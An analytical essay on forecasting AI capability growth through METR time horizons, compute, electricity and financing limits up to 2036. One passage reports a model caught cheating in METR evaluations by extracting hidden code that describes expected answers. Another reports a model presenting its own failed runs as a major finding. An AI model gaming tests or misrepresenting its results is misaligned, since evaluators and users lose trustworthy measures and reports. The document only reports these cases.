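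### A worked example

Suppose a model succeeds in 77% of its attempts at 16-minute tasks and 23% of its attempts at 256-minute tasks. The logarithms of the odds are about 1.2 and −1.2. Going from 16 to 256 minutes takes four doublings, so the logarithm falls by 0.6 per doubling, which gives β = 0.6 and α = 3.6. The logarithm reaches zero after two doublings, so the model's time horizon is 64 minutes. METR finds the curve that best fits all the tasks at once.

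If a later model had a time horizon ten times as long, 640 minutes, and the same slope, it would complete 64-minute tasks 88% of the time, up from 50%, and 16-minute tasks 96% of the time, up from 77%. A customer who only has hour-long jobs would therefore see about a quarter as many failures, a large improvement but well short of tenfold.

The 50% success rate is an average over tasks that vary widely. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest, so trying again would not help with many of them.

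### From seven months to 3.6

Kwa and colleagues tested 13 leading models released between 2019 and early 2025. The best, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a time horizon of around 50 minutes. Time horizons had doubled about every seven months, and they noted that the pace might have picked up in 2024. By August 2025, ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 135 days for 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 days historically.

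In early 2026 METR released Time Horizon 1.1, a revised set of 228 tasks with flawed ones removed and longer ones added. The LessWrong post *METR time horizons now 10x year* puts the growth in time horizons since 2024 at about ten times a year, compared with 3.3 times under the old estimate. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives the earlier pace as a doubling every four months. The estimates probably differ because the doubling time depends on which models and dates are included.

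METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. The new suite has much longer tasks, as well as open-ended ones that a program cannot score. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of tasks AI can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

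| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 4 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | about 50 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 hours 50 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | by October 2026 | about a work week |

The figure for Opus 4.5 comes from AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview with a METR researcher, and the figure for Opus 4.6 comes from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). If a work week is 40 hours, time horizons grew about 48-fold in some 20 months between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-6 Astra. That is also a doubling every 3.6 months, but METR measured the two models on different task suites, so the close match may be partly luck.

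At 3.32 doublings per tenfold gain, these rates work out as follows.

| Doubling time | Time per tenfold gain | Gain after ten years at that pace |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 23 months | about 145,000 times |
| 4 months | 13 months | about a billion times |
| 3.6 months | 12 months | about ten billion times |
| 36 months | 10 years | ten times |

The leading models would become ten times more capable in the next decade even if they improved at only a tenth of the latest pace. They would also get there if they had one more year like the last and then made no progress for nine years. In either case, the leading model at the end of the decade would succeed at ten-week tasks half the time.

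The last column also shows why it is unreasonable to extend the fast trend for ten years. Ten billion work weeks is about 200 million years of one person's labour, and people could divide any project of that size into parts. Long before the ten years are over, either the trend will slow down or time horizon will stop being a sensible measure.

### Whether reasoning models caused the speed-up

If AI progress has sped up, the change should appear on other measures too. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) compares eight possible curves on each of four measures: the Epoch Capabilities Index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of several mathematics tests, and an index based on WeirdML.

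The simplest curve was a straight line fitted to the logarithm of time horizon, which means a constant doubling time. Another had two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others. A third allowed a single bend wherever the data suggested it. The other five curved upwards with varying steepness, and the most extreme, a hyperbola, reaches infinity on a specific date. Researchers fitted each curve to the early models only, checked its predictions for the later ones, then added one more model and repeated the process. They judged the curves mainly by their average error over the next six months. Testing predictions this way guards against choosing a flexible curve that follows past data closely but predicts badly.

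Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, and the pair of straight lines fit the data best overall. Reasoning models started with a jump in performance and then improved about two to three times as fast as other models. The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fit it best.

Epoch AI offers a plausible explanation for the exception. WeirdML allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers have not focused reinforcement learning on those conditions. The three measures that accelerated consist largely of programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answer, so training can reward success automatically. But WeirdML had only about a year of data from before the first reasoning models, so the analysis might have missed a modest change of pace.

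The timing of the speedup fits reasoning models well, but it can't show how much they contributed, because in the same few months developers also used more reinforcement learning and more computing power for each answer. Several of the upward curves predicted almost as well as the two lines, so the data don't show whether progress sped up once and then held steady or is still speeding up. These two possibilities would lead to enormously different results over ten years, but they put the next tenfold gain at nearly the same date.

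The gains from a one-off change in training could also run out. *METR time horizons now 10x year* predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of compute spending and can no longer grow faster than the total. METR's November figure shows no slowdown yet. If the pace returned to a doubling every seven months, a tenfold gain would still take less than two years.

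### Software tasks with answers that a program can check

The most common objection is that METR's tasks are unlike most work. They come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and they have clear instructions and a definite test of success. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticises how people share the chart online, often to suggest that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers, a conclusion the tasks alone cannot support. METR itself gives three reasons why an eight-hour time horizon would not mean that AI could automate all jobs. One is that most jobs involve other people and goals that no algorithm can score.

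METR replies that AI seems to start from a lower level on other kinds of work but follow a similar trend. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 features that make real work messy, such as limited resources or surroundings that change during the job. Models did worse on the messier tasks than on clean ones of the same length, but they improved at a similar rate on both. In a later study of other fields, METR again found that time horizons grew exponentially, though from very different levels. It expects time horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude.

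If that is right, the objection matters a great deal for what AI can do today but much less for whether it will improve tenfold. Going from one-minute tasks to ten-minute tasks takes the same number of doublings as going from one-week tasks to ten-week tasks. However, the evidence for similar trends comes mostly from tasks that a program can score. METR also found that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when automatic tests score it.

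The headline figures also look longer because METR's professionals lacked context. They were new to each task, more like freelancers than established employees. Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to make a few repairs to METR's own software as the people who maintained it. On that basis, a task that takes a newcomer 40 hours might take somebody who knows the project two to eight. The comparison covered only a few jobs at one organisation, but the gap is large enough to matter when interpreting a figure such as "a work week".

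### Too few long tasks

Most of METR's original tasks took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), and the best models soon completed most of them. Cotra, who works at METR, gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon, which is six to 79 times Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50 minutes a year earlier. The interval is wide because the model fails so few tasks that two or three results can change the estimate by many hours. In May 2026 METR warned that figures above 16 hours were unreliable.

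A month later, METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks and could not set an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR thought the results were roughly on trend, but it based that judgement partly on information from Anthropic. It made a similar judgement about the next version, Claude Mythos 5.2, which it described only as "a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks" (METR, 2026).

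Cheating added to the uncertainty. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same software. In one case, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The model's measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and treated runs that involved cheating.

METR's November suite is meant to address the shortage, but timing people on week-long tasks is slow and expensive. Faisal reports that most of the human times in the new suite are estimates. The previous suite already had this problem. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that METR used an expert's estimate for 29% of its tasks.

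Errors in the estimates of how long tasks take people may have little effect on the trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for these errors. An error as large as the typical difference between two people moved the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If every task takes people twice as long as METR estimates, every time horizon doubles and the growth rate stays the same.

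An error in only the long tasks would distort the trend more, and METR relies most on estimates for those tasks. Suppose the experts' guesses for week-long tasks are twice the true values, while the times for hour-long tasks are correct. Then one of the 5.6 doublings between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-6 Astra never happened. The doubling time would be 4.4 months instead of 3.6, and a tenfold gain would take between 14 and 15 months instead of 12. Growth would still be many times faster than a tenfold gain in a decade requires. ErnestScribbler also points out that METR may have given its harder tasks to stronger professionals. If so, an average professional would take longer than the recorded times on those tasks, and the true trend would be steeper.

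### Tenfold gains of different sizes

Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at Berkeley, question the assumption behind METR's curve that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. They dropped this assumption and used the results of 26 AI systems to estimate how difficult each of the 228 tasks was for those systems.

Difficulty for AI rose steadily with the time a task takes people over most of the range, but it was almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes. A model whose time horizon rose from 3 to 30 minutes had therefore made a much smaller advance than one that went from 30 minutes to five hours, although both gains are tenfold. This difficulty curve also predicted success on held-out tasks better than METR's did.

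This is good evidence that multiplying task length by the same factor does not always reflect the same gain in ability, but it casts less doubt on the recent trend. The leading models passed 30 minutes by early 2025, and above that length, task difficulty again rises almost in proportion to the logarithm of human time. The flat stretch can therefore explain some of the growth after GPT-4, which had a time horizon of about four minutes, but not the growth from 50 minutes to a work week. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that growth has been exponential. However, their data end in May 2026, and nobody has yet done the same analysis for tasks that take weeks.

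### Success half the time

An AI fails at about half of the tasks whose length matches its 50% time horizon. For work where mistakes are expensive or hard to notice, that horizon greatly overstates the length of the tasks a user can safely hand over.

METR also publishes time horizons at 80% success. Kwa and colleagues found that these were roughly five times shorter than the horizons at 50% success but grew at a similar rate. A factor of five is 2.3 doublings. If the horizon doubles every seven months, models reach a given task length at 80% success about 16 months after earlier models reached it at 50%. If it doubles every 3.6 months, the delay is about eight months.

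The model in the worked example has a 50% time horizon of 64 minutes and an 80% time horizon of about 13 minutes. If its curve keeps the same shape, its 99% time horizon is only 19 seconds. That is 7.7 doublings below the 50% figure, so even at the latest pace, AI would reach a 99% success rate on tasks of a given length more than two years after it reached 50%. METR does not report a 99% time horizon because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could distort the result. It expects the 99% trend to be similar. The 80% results make that reasonable, but it is still an extrapolation.

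### Judgement

The November update also tests work that is hard to score. In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations that METR's researchers could use. According to Newsroom America, the researchers found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. METR had noticed a similar weakness in Claude Mythos 5 in June, when the model chose poor measures of success on an open-ended research task.

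AI judgement shows signs of improvement. Faisal reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar" on the evaluation-design task, while every model from a year earlier was "clearly below the bar". But these ratings rank models without measuring the gaps between them, and METR has only a few such tasks, so nobody can calculate a doubling time for judgement. Matt Putz of METR told MIT Technology Review that such tasks are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify".

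The gap probably comes from how developers train reasoning models. During training, a program can score code in seconds, but it may take years to learn whether a research direction was a good choice. Judgement could therefore keep improving more slowly than programming, and a tenfold gain on METR's main chart would then be weak evidence of how much judgement had improved.

### Tests on real work

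Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work. In the first round, six models attempted 11 realistic tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Human reviewers scored the work against a list of the qualities they would expect from an employee's work. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could hand the task over to the model (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

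The leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. The items they missed were often the hardest, so this score overstates how close they were to doing the job. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of the runs returned nothing, then presented these failures as a major finding about the models it was testing. When asked for a chart in Epoch AI's style, Fable 5.1 included so much information that the chart was hard to read. Both did better on well-defined work such as coding and data analysis. Hong and colleagues would have rejected or sent back every output if a person had submitted it.

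In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including the two newer ones named in its title, which had the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. None of the six met the employee standard.

Eleven tasks at one research organisation are a small sample. The grading is also all or nothing, which can hide steady progress, because a model that goes from meeting 40% of the requirements to meeting 90% still fails. When a model does pass, the change can be sudden. Epoch AI removed a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try, and Epoch's staff now partly automate that step.

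The largest reported gap between METR's trend and ordinary work comes from *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026), which uses data OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's use of AI. At 80% success, Naam puts the time horizon on real tasks at about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine minutes at Google. Naam also used each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index to estimate its time horizon based on METR's trend. Those estimates were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

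Context could explain much of this gap. METR found that contractors take 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers, so if the companies' figures refer to the time their own experienced staff would need, the gap would shrink to between two and eight times. Messier goals and stricter judges could explain some of the rest. If the gap stays constant, even a large one would only delay when AI reaches each level of ability.

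Naam also found that OpenAI's time horizon on real tasks grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would predict, and this finding is harder to answer. If that continues, the doubling times from METR's suite will not apply to the work people give to AI. Four months of data from one company are not enough to establish a trend, and even much slower growth could bring a tenfold gain by 2036. But a tenfold gain would raise OpenAI's 80% time horizon only from 16 minutes to 2 hours 40 minutes, far short of the week-long tasks on METR's chart.

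## Computing power to 2030 and beyond

Computing power is the main thing AI developers buy to make better models, and both training compute and time horizon have grown exponentially since 2019. But chip factories and power stations take years to build, so growth in computing power may slow. How much a slowdown would affect a tenfold gain in capability depends on how much more computing power that gain requires.

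Leading developers have raised the training compute of their largest models about fourfold a year, which amounts to a tenfold rise every 20 months.

### A forecast for 2030

In 2024 Epoch AI predicted that by 2030 a developer could train a model with 2 × 10^29 FLOP, about 10,000 times the training compute of GPT-4. It compared this increase to the one from GPT-2, which wrote rudimentary text in 2019, to GPT-4. The researchers extended the fourfold yearly growth in training compute and looked for physical limits that might stop it. They did not predict that companies would pay the hundreds of billions of dollars required.

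Training compute was growing on schedule when developers last disclosed enough to check. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. The largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26, according to Epoch AI. Grok 4 came out in July 2025, 28 months after GPT-4. Fourfold annual growth would multiply compute by 4^(28/12) ≈ 25 in that time, which matches the actual increase. At the same pace, the remaining factor of 400 would take until late 2029.

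Developers now publish little about their largest models, so outsiders can't be sure the trend has held since then. Leading models also no longer need record compute. Anthropic says most of its 2026 Claude models took less than 10^26 FLOP. Still, *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report by Epoch AI for Google DeepMind, reached a similar conclusion to the original forecast. It projected that the largest models of 2030 would use 1,000 times the compute of the largest in 2025, on hardware costing about $200 billion.

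The 2024 forecast considered four limits. It measured chip supply in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same computing power. A gigawatt (GW) is a billion watts, enough for about 750,000 American homes.

| Limit | Expected by 2030 | Largest training run it allows, in FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1 to 5 GW | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Power across several sites | 2 to 45 GW | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
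| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Latency (delays within training) | A minimum time for each step | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

Epoch AI expected power to run short first, and chips second.

### The power for one training run

The power estimate starts from Llama 3.1 405B, a model that Meta trained with 4 × 10^25 FLOP on 16,000 H100 chips. Counting cooling and other equipment, each chip needs about 1,700 watts, so the whole system needed 27 megawatts. A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP is 5,000 times as large. It would not need 5,000 times the power, for three reasons:

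- Chips do about 28% more work per watt each year, or about four times as much by 2030.
- Developers can store numbers in 8 bits instead of 16, which roughly doubles the work per watt.
- A run that lasts three times as long needs only a third of the power at any moment.

Together these give a factor of 4 × 2 × 3 = 24. Dividing 5,000 by 24 gives about 208, and 208 times 27 MW is 5.6 GW, which Epoch AI rounds to 6 GW. Large aluminium smelters, among the most power-intensive factories, need about 1 GW. US data centres together drew about 20 GW on average in 2024.

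Developers cannot keep increasing training compute by making runs longer. Epoch AI found that leading training runs had lengthened by a factor of 1.4 a year since 2020, and that runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense. On that trend, runs will reach this limit around 2027. Training compute has grown fourfold a year, with longer runs contributing a factor of 1.4 and additional chips and better use of them contributing the remaining 2.9. Once runs stop lengthening, maintaining that growth will require the full fourfold increase to come from chips and how well they are used.

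To see whether one company could obtain 6 GW, Epoch AI assumed that American data-centre capacity would grow 15% a year, from 40 GW to about 90 GW in 2030. Ordinary internet services would take 60 GW, leaving 30 GW for AI. If the best-supplied company had a third of the AI capacity and put 80% of its share into one training run, that run could use about 8 GW.

That power would be spread over many sites, which would have to exchange results after every step of training. Even an 11,000-kilometre loop of optical fibre would delay each exchange by only about a tenth of a second. Epoch AI therefore thought developers would find it easier to link distant data centres than to power them.

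### Chips, data and latency

Besides a fast processor, an AI chip needs high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data quickly enough to keep the processor busy, and advanced packaging, a demanding manufacturing step that joins the two. In 2024 both were scarcer than the processors. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC could package about 15,000 silicon wafers a month at the end of 2023 and planned to more than double that within a year. A training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would take almost 20 million H100-equivalents. If no company could get more than a fifth of the supply, the world would need about 100 million for one company to have enough.

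A common rule for data is to train on about 20 tokens per parameter. The indexed web holds roughly 500 trillion tokens of distinct text, enough for a model with 25 trillion parameters. At six operations per parameter per token, training that model would take 7.5 × 10^28 FLOP, a little over a third of the forecast. Epoch AI estimated that images and video could add the equivalent of another 400 trillion tokens. With 900 trillion tokens, the same calculation gives 2.4 × 10^29 FLOP, just enough to match the forecast.

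Models can also produce training data. This works best where checking an answer is easier than finding one, as in programming and mathematics. Epoch AI estimated that producing a model's data this way might take about as much compute as training on it, which would double the total compute needed. This was speculative for large models in 2024, but reinforcement learning has since made it routine. A shortage of data therefore looks less likely to stop growth than it did in 2024, at least in fields where a program can check the answers.

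Latency matters because some steps of training must happen in order. Chips process one batch of text together, update the parameters, and only then start the next batch. Each batch must also pass through the model's layers one after another, forwards to make predictions and backwards to work out the updates. On 2024 hardware, each layer took at least 120 microseconds per batch.

If a model has 1,000 layers, each batch takes at least 0.12 seconds, so a nine-month run has time for about 200 million batches. With 60 million tokens per batch, the model can process 12 quadrillion tokens, 800 times as many as in the largest known training sets of 2024. Communication between machines would reduce this number, but the limit set by latency is still far off.

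### Chip supply since the forecast

Chip makers have kept up well so far. They had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents in total by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Worldwide computing capacity grew 2.6-fold over the latest year on record, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. If it keeps growing at that rate, the total will pass 100 million in late 2027, more than two years earlier than the forecast requires.

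Growth has slowed, however. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the computing power added each quarter was growing about sixfold a year in 2023, but has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. Signs of a further slowdown are not statistically significant and may reflect only a pause before sales of Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin.

The leading developers' computing power has grown faster than the world's total. OpenAI had 0.2 GW of data-centre capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Its chips also improved, so its computing power grew about fourfold a year, while the world's stock tripled in 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic could outpace the world's total because they started small. Epoch AI estimates that together they used only 15% to 20% of the world's working AI computing power at the end of 2025.

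That room to grow will run out. If the two companies start with 20% of the world's computing power and quadruple theirs every year while the world's triples, their share will double in two and a half years and reach about 80% in five. After that, they can grow only slightly faster than the whole industry. Epoch AI calculates that continued fourfold growth would then require total spending on AI hardware to more than double every year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, spending would exceed $8 trillion in 2030.

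Demand is not holding the industry back. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that the world's capacity to run models grows about 3.4-fold a year, while the number of tokens users want grows about tenfold. The comparison is rough, because a token from a small model takes far less computing power than one from a large model. But rental prices for AI chips rose by about 30% in early 2026, which also suggests that computing power was scarce. Developers have to divide their supply between serving paying customers and training models.

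### Waiting for electricity

Electricity is now harder to obtain than chips in the United States, which has most of the world's AI computing power. Kathryn Burke of the insurance firm Marsh told Fortune (2026) that access to power was "probably the number one, if not top five" bottleneck for American data centres.

*AI is going to run out of power* (Horton, 2026) reports that American AI data centres had about 5 GW of capacity in 2025 and cites a projection of 50 GW by 2030. Another five years at the same growth rate would bring them to 500 GW by 2035, when they would use more electricity than all American homes, businesses and other customers buy today.

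Other forecasts are far lower. The research firm BloombergNEF expects all American data centres, including those for ordinary internet services, to need 106 GW by 2035, according to ITPro's *US data center power demand forecast to hit 106GW by 2035*. Even this forecast was 36% above the firm's previous one.

Connecting power stations and data centres to the grid is a large part of the problem. *The AI race is hitting an energy wall* (Mills, 2026) reports, citing research by the bank Goldman Sachs, that a typical project in the United States takes about five years from application to operation, and that projects with about 2,600 GW of generation and storage are waiting for a connection. That is more than twice the capacity already on the grid, although developers will never build many of these projects.

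Some companies avoid the wait by running gas turbines beside the data centre, but large turbines now take more than five years to arrive. Solar panels and batteries arrive sooner, and Horton, who spent eight years in the British government's energy department, thinks they could supply sites of about 100 megawatts. Gigawatt sites also need high-voltage transformers, which manufacturers make to order and have lately taken five years or more to deliver.

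Makers of electrical transformers have reason to expand cautiously. American companies added more than 200 GW of power plants between 2000 and 2005, and then demand collapsed. ABB, one of the largest transformer makers, closed factories and cut a tenth of its transformer staff. An AI company that wants transformers in 2032 may have to pay for a factory now, or at least guarantee orders.

Delays have already begun. Developers planned about 12 GW of large American data-centre campuses for 2026, but only a third of that capacity was under construction, according to Bloomberg figures that Horton cites. Goldman Sachs counted 86 projects that developers had cancelled or significantly delayed since January, 76 of them because of local opposition.

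The largest sites have nevertheless kept growing. The record for power at one AI data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. An Anthropic and Amazon site in Indiana has reached about 1.1 GW. If the record keeps doubling at that rate, it will reach 6 GW about two years later. The richest developers can therefore probably power a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP by 2030. It is much less certain that the whole industry can reach 50 GW.

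### Money and construction times

Money is likely to be the next limit. Spending on AI chips and data centres will approach a rate of $1 trillion a year in 2026, about 3% of American economic output. The five largest American cloud companies were on course to spend more on equipment in the third quarter than their operations brought in, according to Epoch AI. They can keep doing this only by borrowing, using their savings or selling shares.

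Lenders have so far been willing to finance AI computing power. Anthropic announced a $50 billion building programme when its sales were running at less than $9 billion a year. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of loans behind it. A separate company borrows money to buy the chips and leases them to Anthropic. If Anthropic stops paying, the chip designer Broadcom covers much of the lenders' loss. Most of the protected debt pays 5.75% interest, while the unprotected debt, which is also repaid last, pays 8.5%.

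Lenders supplied $4.5 billion even without Broadcom's protection, which is good evidence that money was not the immediate limit in early 2026. An article in The Information, however, calls capital the main bottleneck, not computing power. Both views could be right for different borrowers, since a smaller company may have no supplier willing to guarantee its debts. A fall in AI revenue would hurt both the developers and the suppliers that back them.

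Large projects also take longer. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated how long it takes to obtain more computing power at different scales.

| What the developer needs | Typical wait |
|---|---|
| Rented chips | Almost none |
| Tens of thousands of its own chips | About six months |
| A new data centre | 1 to 2 years |
| A very large data centre with its own power plant | 2 to 3 years |
| A new advanced chip factory | 4 to 5 years |

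Each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to the time an expansion takes. Investors usually want to see what the last expansion earned before they pay for the next, so longer waits slow growth. If OpenAI's stock of computing equipment kept growing 2.2-fold a year, it would be worth $1 trillion around 2030. Epoch AI expected the longer waits to delay this until around 2035.

OpenAI has not slowed down yet. Its president testified that it would spend $50 billion on computing power in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. Anthropic's spending is growing about fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. But most of the computing power that came into use in 2026 was from projects that started before the longest waits applied. Growth around 2028 will be a fairer test of the forecast, because it will depend on chip factories and power stations that companies had to order years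 earlier.

### What growth to 2036 would require

Present growth cannot last until 2036 on anything like today's electricity supply. If American AI computing power grew 2.5-fold a year from 2025 to 2035, it would end up about 9,500 times as large. If chips keep doing 28% more work per watt each year, they will be about 12 times as efficient after ten years, so AI would still need 800 times as much electrical power. That is 4,000 GW, more than three times the capacity of all American power stations in 2024.

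Horton's 500 GW would support slower growth. A hundred times the power and 12 times the efficiency would give about 1,200 times the computing power, or roughly one doubling a year. Even that would require adding 90 GW a year to go from 50 GW in 2030 to 500 GW in 2035. This is more than twice the rate at which American companies built power plants between 2000 and 2005.

It would also be very expensive. The Indiana site cost about $32 billion per gigawatt, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has put the cost at up to $50 billion. At those prices, 90 GW would cost $3 trillion to $4.5 trillion a year, or 9% to 14% of current American output. This does not include replacing old chips. Companies could build some of the capacity abroad, but the total cost would be similar. Governments and investors might accept it if AI were already making the economy grow much faster. Otherwise, the growth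 in computing power will probably slow sharply in the early 2030s, if not before.

### From computing power to time horizon

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, set out a model of what such a slowdown would do. Their first equation is

Y = F(AC).

Y is the 50% time horizon, C is training compute and A is algorithmic efficiency. The product AC is effective compute, and F is the function that turns it into a time horizon. Doubling training compute therefore has the same effect as doubling algorithmic efficiency.

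The second equation describes how algorithms improve:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) E^λ.

The left side is the speed at which A rises, and E is the compute that researchers use for experiments. λ sets how much it helps to run more experiments. β, which is unrelated to the slope in METR's curve, sets how much harder further improvements become to find as algorithms get better. Economists use the same equation to study how research produces new ideas.

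Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate of algorithmic efficiency, which is proportional to E^λ / A^β. If E grows steadily, this rate rises when A lags behind and falls when A gets too far ahead, so it settles at λ/β times the growth rate of E. Whitfill and colleagues cite an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI, so doubling the compute for experiments eventually makes algorithms about 1.9 times as efficient.

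Now let γ be the percentage by which time horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%. If training compute and experimental compute both grow at the rate g, then

growth of time horizon = γ(1 + λ/β)g.

The 1 stands for the direct effect of larger training runs, and λ/β for the indirect effect through better algorithms. Slower growth in computing power reduces both effects. If γ is constant, halving the growth rate of computing power halves the growth rate of time horizon.

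Whitfill and colleagues infer that γ is constant from the steady growth of both computing power and time horizon between 2019 and 2025. This is weak evidence on its own, because any two quantities that grow at steady rates have a constant ratio between their growth rates, even if neither affects the other. Support for the claim that more computing power lengthens time horizons has to come from the equations and other tests.

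### Two families of models

One such test compares models that differ in training compute but use nearly the same algorithms. Whitfill and colleagues chose two model families that each come in several sizes, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. They measured Llama's time horizons on METR's tasks, less carefully than METR usually does, and estimated others from benchmark scores. If γ is constant, plotting the logarithm of time horizon against the logarithm of compute should give a straight line for each family, with the same slope for both.

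Once the researchers had allowed for differences in starting level, a single slope explained 91% of the variation in 30 data points, covering about four orders of magnitude of compute. The line flattened somewhat at the highest levels of compute. One reason may be that Meta trained every size of Llama on the same text, so its largest models had too little data for their size. Correcting for this raised the share explained to 95%. The slope was about 0.45, so ten times the compute, with the same algorithms, made the time horizon about 2.8 times as long.

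Two model families are a small sample, and neither consists of reasoning models. The remaining curve could also mean that extra compute brings diminishing gains. When Whitfill and colleagues allowed for this, the projected delay to the one-week time horizon from slower growth in computing power rose from two years to seven.

### A month-long task in 2029 or 2033

The researchers then applied the model to OpenAI's plans as reported in the press, in which computing power grows at about its historical rate until 2028 and more slowly afterwards. A model would reach a time horizon of one month in 2029 under the old trend, but in 2033 with the slowdown. At 80% success, the delay would be seven years, because models reach that level later and more of the progress towards it falls in the slow years.

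Progress has already outpaced part of this forecast. If GPT-5's time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes had doubled every seven months, it would have reached a 40-hour work week around the start of 2028. GPT-6 Astra reached about that length by October 2026. At the latest pace, the two more doublings needed to reach a working month would take seven to eight months, ending in 2027, before OpenAI's planned slowdown begins.

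Growth in computing power did not speed up along with growth in time horizon. The world's capacity grew more slowly in 2026 than in 2023, and OpenAI's continued to grow at about its earlier pace. The extra growth in time horizon must have come largely from other sources, most likely new training methods such as those behind reasoning models. This is evidence against a fixed ratio between the two growth rates. A slowdown in computing power could still hold back progress, because those methods also use a great deal of it.

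### A tenfold gain from 31% a year

Under the model, a tenfold gain in a decade requires surprisingly little growth in computing power. On the older, slower trend, time horizon doubled every seven months, or 12/7 ≈ 1.71 times a year. Computing power grew fourfold a year, which is two doublings, so each doubling of computing power came with 1.71 / 2 ≈ 0.857 doublings of time horizon.

A tenfold gain in time horizon takes 3.32 doublings, which require 3.32 / 0.857 ≈ 3.88 doublings of computing power. Computing power would therefore have to grow by a factor of about 14.7 over ten years, or 31% a year, compared with 300% a year for fourfold annual growth.

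Better chips could supply most of this growth. Chips do about 28% more work per watt each year and about 30% more per dollar. If those rates continued, a developer with a fixed budget and electricity supply could therefore increase its computing power by close to 31% a year by replacing old chips with new ones. The following table applies the same ratio to different amounts of American AI power in 2035, starting from 5 GW in 2025.

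| Power for AI in 2035 | Computing power, compared with 2025 | Time horizon, compared with 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 GW | 12 times | 8 times |
| 50 GW | 120 times | 60 times |
| 500 GW | 1,200 times | 430 times |
| 4,000 GW | 9,500 times | 2,600 times |

The second row is close to BloombergNEF's forecast if AI takes about half of the 106 GW. Even this much slower expansion gives a sixtyfold gain. The gain is less than tenfold only in the first row, where AI's power supply does not grow for ten years.

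The result holds fairly well even if returns are weaker. If each doubling of computing power added only half as much to time horizon as it did in the past, computing power would have to grow 71% a year, or 215-fold over ten years, which falls between the second and third rows. That would take a serious industrial effort, but the world's capacity is now growing much faster.

### If research labour matters too

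The model's main assumption is that compute, not researchers' labour, limits algorithmic progress. Whitfill and colleagues chose this assumption partly because it keeps the equations simple, and they describe it as contestable.

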